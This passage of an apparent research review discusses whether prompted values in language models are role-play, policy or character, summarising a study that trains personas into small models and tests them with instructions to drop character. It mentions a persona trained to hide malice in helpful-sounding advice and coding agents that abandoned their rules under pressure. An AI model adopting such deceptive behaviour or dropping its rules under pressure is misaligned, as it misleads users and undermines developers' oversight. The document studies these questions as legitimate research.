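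If prompted values are persona-selection role-play, a model's apparent preferences should change when researchers move it to another persona. According to Williams, experiments by Gilg and colleagues (2026) support this prediction. But the result is also compatible with prompted values being genuine. Some philosophers argue that a model creates a persona with its own mental states. On that view, a prompted value could be a genuine value that belongs to the persona and disappears with it. Williams leans towards calling it role-play, because models seem to keep an explicit representation of the current persona that controls much of their behaviour. He compares this to a person who keeps in mind the goal of playing a part, whereas human personality doesn't usually depend on one such representation.

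Shanahan and colleagues point out that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between acting for itself and role-playing somebody who does begins to seem irrelevant in practice. Williams replies that a developer has reason to care even if the emails are identical, because the accounts differ on which situations will bring out dangerous behaviour and which remedies will work.

### The same persona by prompt, steering and training

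*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compares personas produced by a system prompt, by steering and by further training in three small models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Most of the eleven personas describe a manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three have more to do with values: a loving assistant, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

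For each persona, the team wrote about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Training then had two stages:

1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the statements in a system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without the statements. Direct preference optimisation then trained the small model to favour GLM's answers over its own.
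2. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as diary entries and letters to an earlier version of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The team then trained it on this text.

The small model's training prompts never included the statements, so it learned to answer in character without them. For the prompted version, the untrained model received the statements in a system prompt like the one GLM had used. This prompt said that the assistant had "a deep desire" to express these traits and that they shaped its identity, and it didn't mention acting.

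To test how well each persona held, the team collected in-character answers to 500 prompts that they hadn't used in training. They then repeated all 500 prompts with each of eight instructions to drop the character, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier trained on the ordinary answers from every method predicted which of the eleven personas had written each new answer. The team counted a persona as having held if the classifier could still identify it.

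Prompted personas were the most fragile, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steered personas were much more robust in Llama and Gemma but held up poorly in Qwen. Training gave the best average results across the three models, and using both training stages worked better than using only the first.

In a second test, the original model answered a question without a persona, and a trained model then continued the conversation when the user wrote "Tell me more". Nobody asked the trained model to drop its persona. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second answer, as an F1 score (1 is perfect).

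| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After the first stage, a single answer in the old manner was sometimes enough to make the model revert to it. This was much rarer after the second stage. The character account predicts that a persona will become firmer with each round of training, although the actor account can also explain this if training gradually changes the actor.

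### Was the prompted persona only an act?

Maiya and colleagues compare a trained persona to an actor's behaviour offstage and a superficial persona to a performance. They conclude that training changes the assistant's default, while prompts are brittle. The results support this conclusion as a description of behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that the prompted models were pretending.

In this test, the system prompt gives the model a persona, and the user later tells it to drop the persona. If the model goes back to its default, it may only be obeying the later instruction. A model told to answer in French would probably switch to English if the user asked it to, but the switch wouldn't mean that its French had been an act.

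The trained models may have been obeying as well. Five of the eight instructions are to respond naturally or as the model normally would, for example "Only respond in a way that feels most like you". A model trained to be sarcastic normally responds sarcastically, so it can follow these instructions and keep its persona. The other three call for a neutral style or the style of "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". A trained model that stays sarcastic after one of these has failed to follow a reasonable instruction.

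The published comparison averages over all eight instructions. Scoring the two groups separately would be more informative. If the trained models kept their personas in the first group and dropped them in the second, both kinds of model would be doing what the user asked, and the experiment would show only that they have different defaults.

The steering results also suggest that persistence is a poor measure of sincerity, because a persona can be hard to drop without being any more the model's own. The team built each steering vector by comparing a model's answers to "please talk about anything" with and without the persona's system prompt, so the vector reproduces much of the prompt's effect on the model's activations. In Llama and Gemma, the steered persona held up against the instructions far better than the prompted one, though nobody had trained these models on the persona. Steering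 adds no text to the conversation that a later instruction could cancel, and it affects every token whatever the user writes.

### Style or values?

The classifier may also have been recognising style, since a sarcastic or poetic answer is recognisable within a line or two, whatever priorities lie behind it. When asked "Where can I buy steroids?", the paper's example question, the original Llama refused, and so did every other version shown. The sarcastic refusal included a joke that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one included a line about rivers carving stone. Maiya and colleagues say that their training "changes manner over content". The classifier could therefore indicate that a persona had fully survived even if the persona training had not changed the model's decision.

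The classifier had no option for "ordinary assistant", so it had to assign every answer to one of the eleven personas. A model that dropped the loving persona and became an ordinary, considerate chatbot might still have been classified as loving, while one that dropped the misaligned persona would have been much easier to detect. Separate results for the three value-related personas would therefore be more useful than an average over all eleven, but researchers would still need to check what the models chose to do.

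In one test based on choices, the team gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt whichever it preferred without saying which. Another model then inferred the choice from the answer. Repeating this 25,000 times produced a ranking of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models also became less inclined to choose traits opposed to the persona, even though the written statements hadn't mentioned those traits. This looks more like a change of character than obedience to a list. But the test compared models before and after training, so it doesn't show whether a system prompt would have had the same effect, and many of the traits concern manner.

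Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell from 67% to 54% after training on the misaligned persona, while the version trained on the loving persona scored 65%. The test compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, so style can hardly affect the score. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the drop may be by design, because the misaligned persona's statements call for plausible but misleading answers. A simpler explanation is that training on subtly wrong answers made the model worse at producing right ones. Qwen's score on the same test barely changed (from 74.1% to 73.5%).

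### A trained persona can still be a character

Even a trained persona that survived every test would not refute the character account. In a footnote, Maiya and colleagues say that by role-play they mean the assistant playing a part, not the underlying model playing the assistant. Their experiment can therefore help to show whether a persona has become part of the assistant, but not whether the assistant is itself a character the model plays.

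The training method gives the character account some support. GLM wrote the answers used to teach each persona while following a system prompt. Behavior that counts as a performance in GLM then became Llama's default once Llama was trained to reproduce it without the prompt. If GLM was role-playing, it is hard to say at which point in training the behavior stopped being role-play. The natural conclusion is that prompted and trained personas differ in stability, although a defender of the actor account could reply that people also sometimes acquire a trait by first imitating it.

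All three models are small, and larger ones may keep a prompted persona more reliably. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, kept identifying itself as the assistant Paul as long as the persona remained in its system prompt, though nobody in that study told it to stop role-playing.

### What would tell the accounts apart?

Whether a model drops a prompted value on request would be good evidence about role-play if researchers varied both the request ("Stop playing a part" or "that instruction no longer applies") and whether the user or the developer makes it. The actor account predicts that a request to stop playing a part should be enough to make the model drop the value, whoever sends it. The policy account predicts that such a request from a user should have no effect on a developer's rule about honesty, though it might well change the assistant's tone, which users are normally free to choose.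 The character account predicts that a value can also fade without any request, after a few answers in the ordinary assistant's manner. The "Tell me more" test is suited to checking this and would be easy to repeat with prompted values.

Researchers should also give the same requests to a model with no value prompt. If a stronger or longer version of the request made that model give up its trained honesty too, prompted and trained values would seem to differ only in degree.

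Failure to transfer is less useful as evidence, because every account can explain it. An actor may not know how the character would behave in a new task, the policy may not cover the task, or the new setting may make another character more likely. Changes the prompt didn't ask for are more informative. Suppose the prompt contains only a rule, such as "when loyalty and honesty conflict, choose loyalty", and describes no person. On the policy account, the model's sense of humour, politics and taste in music should stay the same. If they shifted towards those of a typical loyal person, the rule would have made the model take on a whole character.

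The coding agents that abandoned their rules under pressure moved towards privacy and security, which training probably favours anyway. That shift fits all three accounts of prompted values: the model could resemble an actor dropping a role, its most likely character could be the default assistant, or it could resemble an employee who took the warnings in the code for a newer policy. A better test would push the model towards a value that neither the prompt nor its training favours, such as tradition in a model told to prize novelty. On the actor account, the model should return to its default. On the character account, it could become a traditionalist if the conversation suggested one strongly enough. On the policy account, the result should depend on who is pushing, so the same argument should work better in an official notice than in a stranger's comment. These tests also need cases where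 the default and the prompted value call for different actions, since ANIMASK found that they usually call for the same one.

Unchanged internal beliefs fit the actor and policy accounts most easily. System prompts hardly changed what Llama 3.3 70B treated as true when it played historical figures, although Williams cites a study by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) as evidence that belief-like states can change with the persona. The character account could fit either result if factual knowledge belongs to the underlying model and only attitudes belong to the character. Attitudes are harder to test, however. Sturgeon and colleagues used facts discovered after a character's death because it is otherwise hard to establish what the character should believe, and values have no discovery dates that would allow the same test.

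Preferences are therefore a better test. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found an internal direction that tracks which of two tasks a model prefers, and that it changed with the persona. This favours the character account, since an actor playing a part or an employee following a policy should keep their own preferences. Steering Gemma 3 27B along the direction also changed which task it chose. But the same intervention had no effect in the larger Qwen3.5 122B, and removing the direction barely changed a model's ordinary choices. Until researchers find the preferences that those choices depend on, they can't tell whether a persona replaces them or only hides them.
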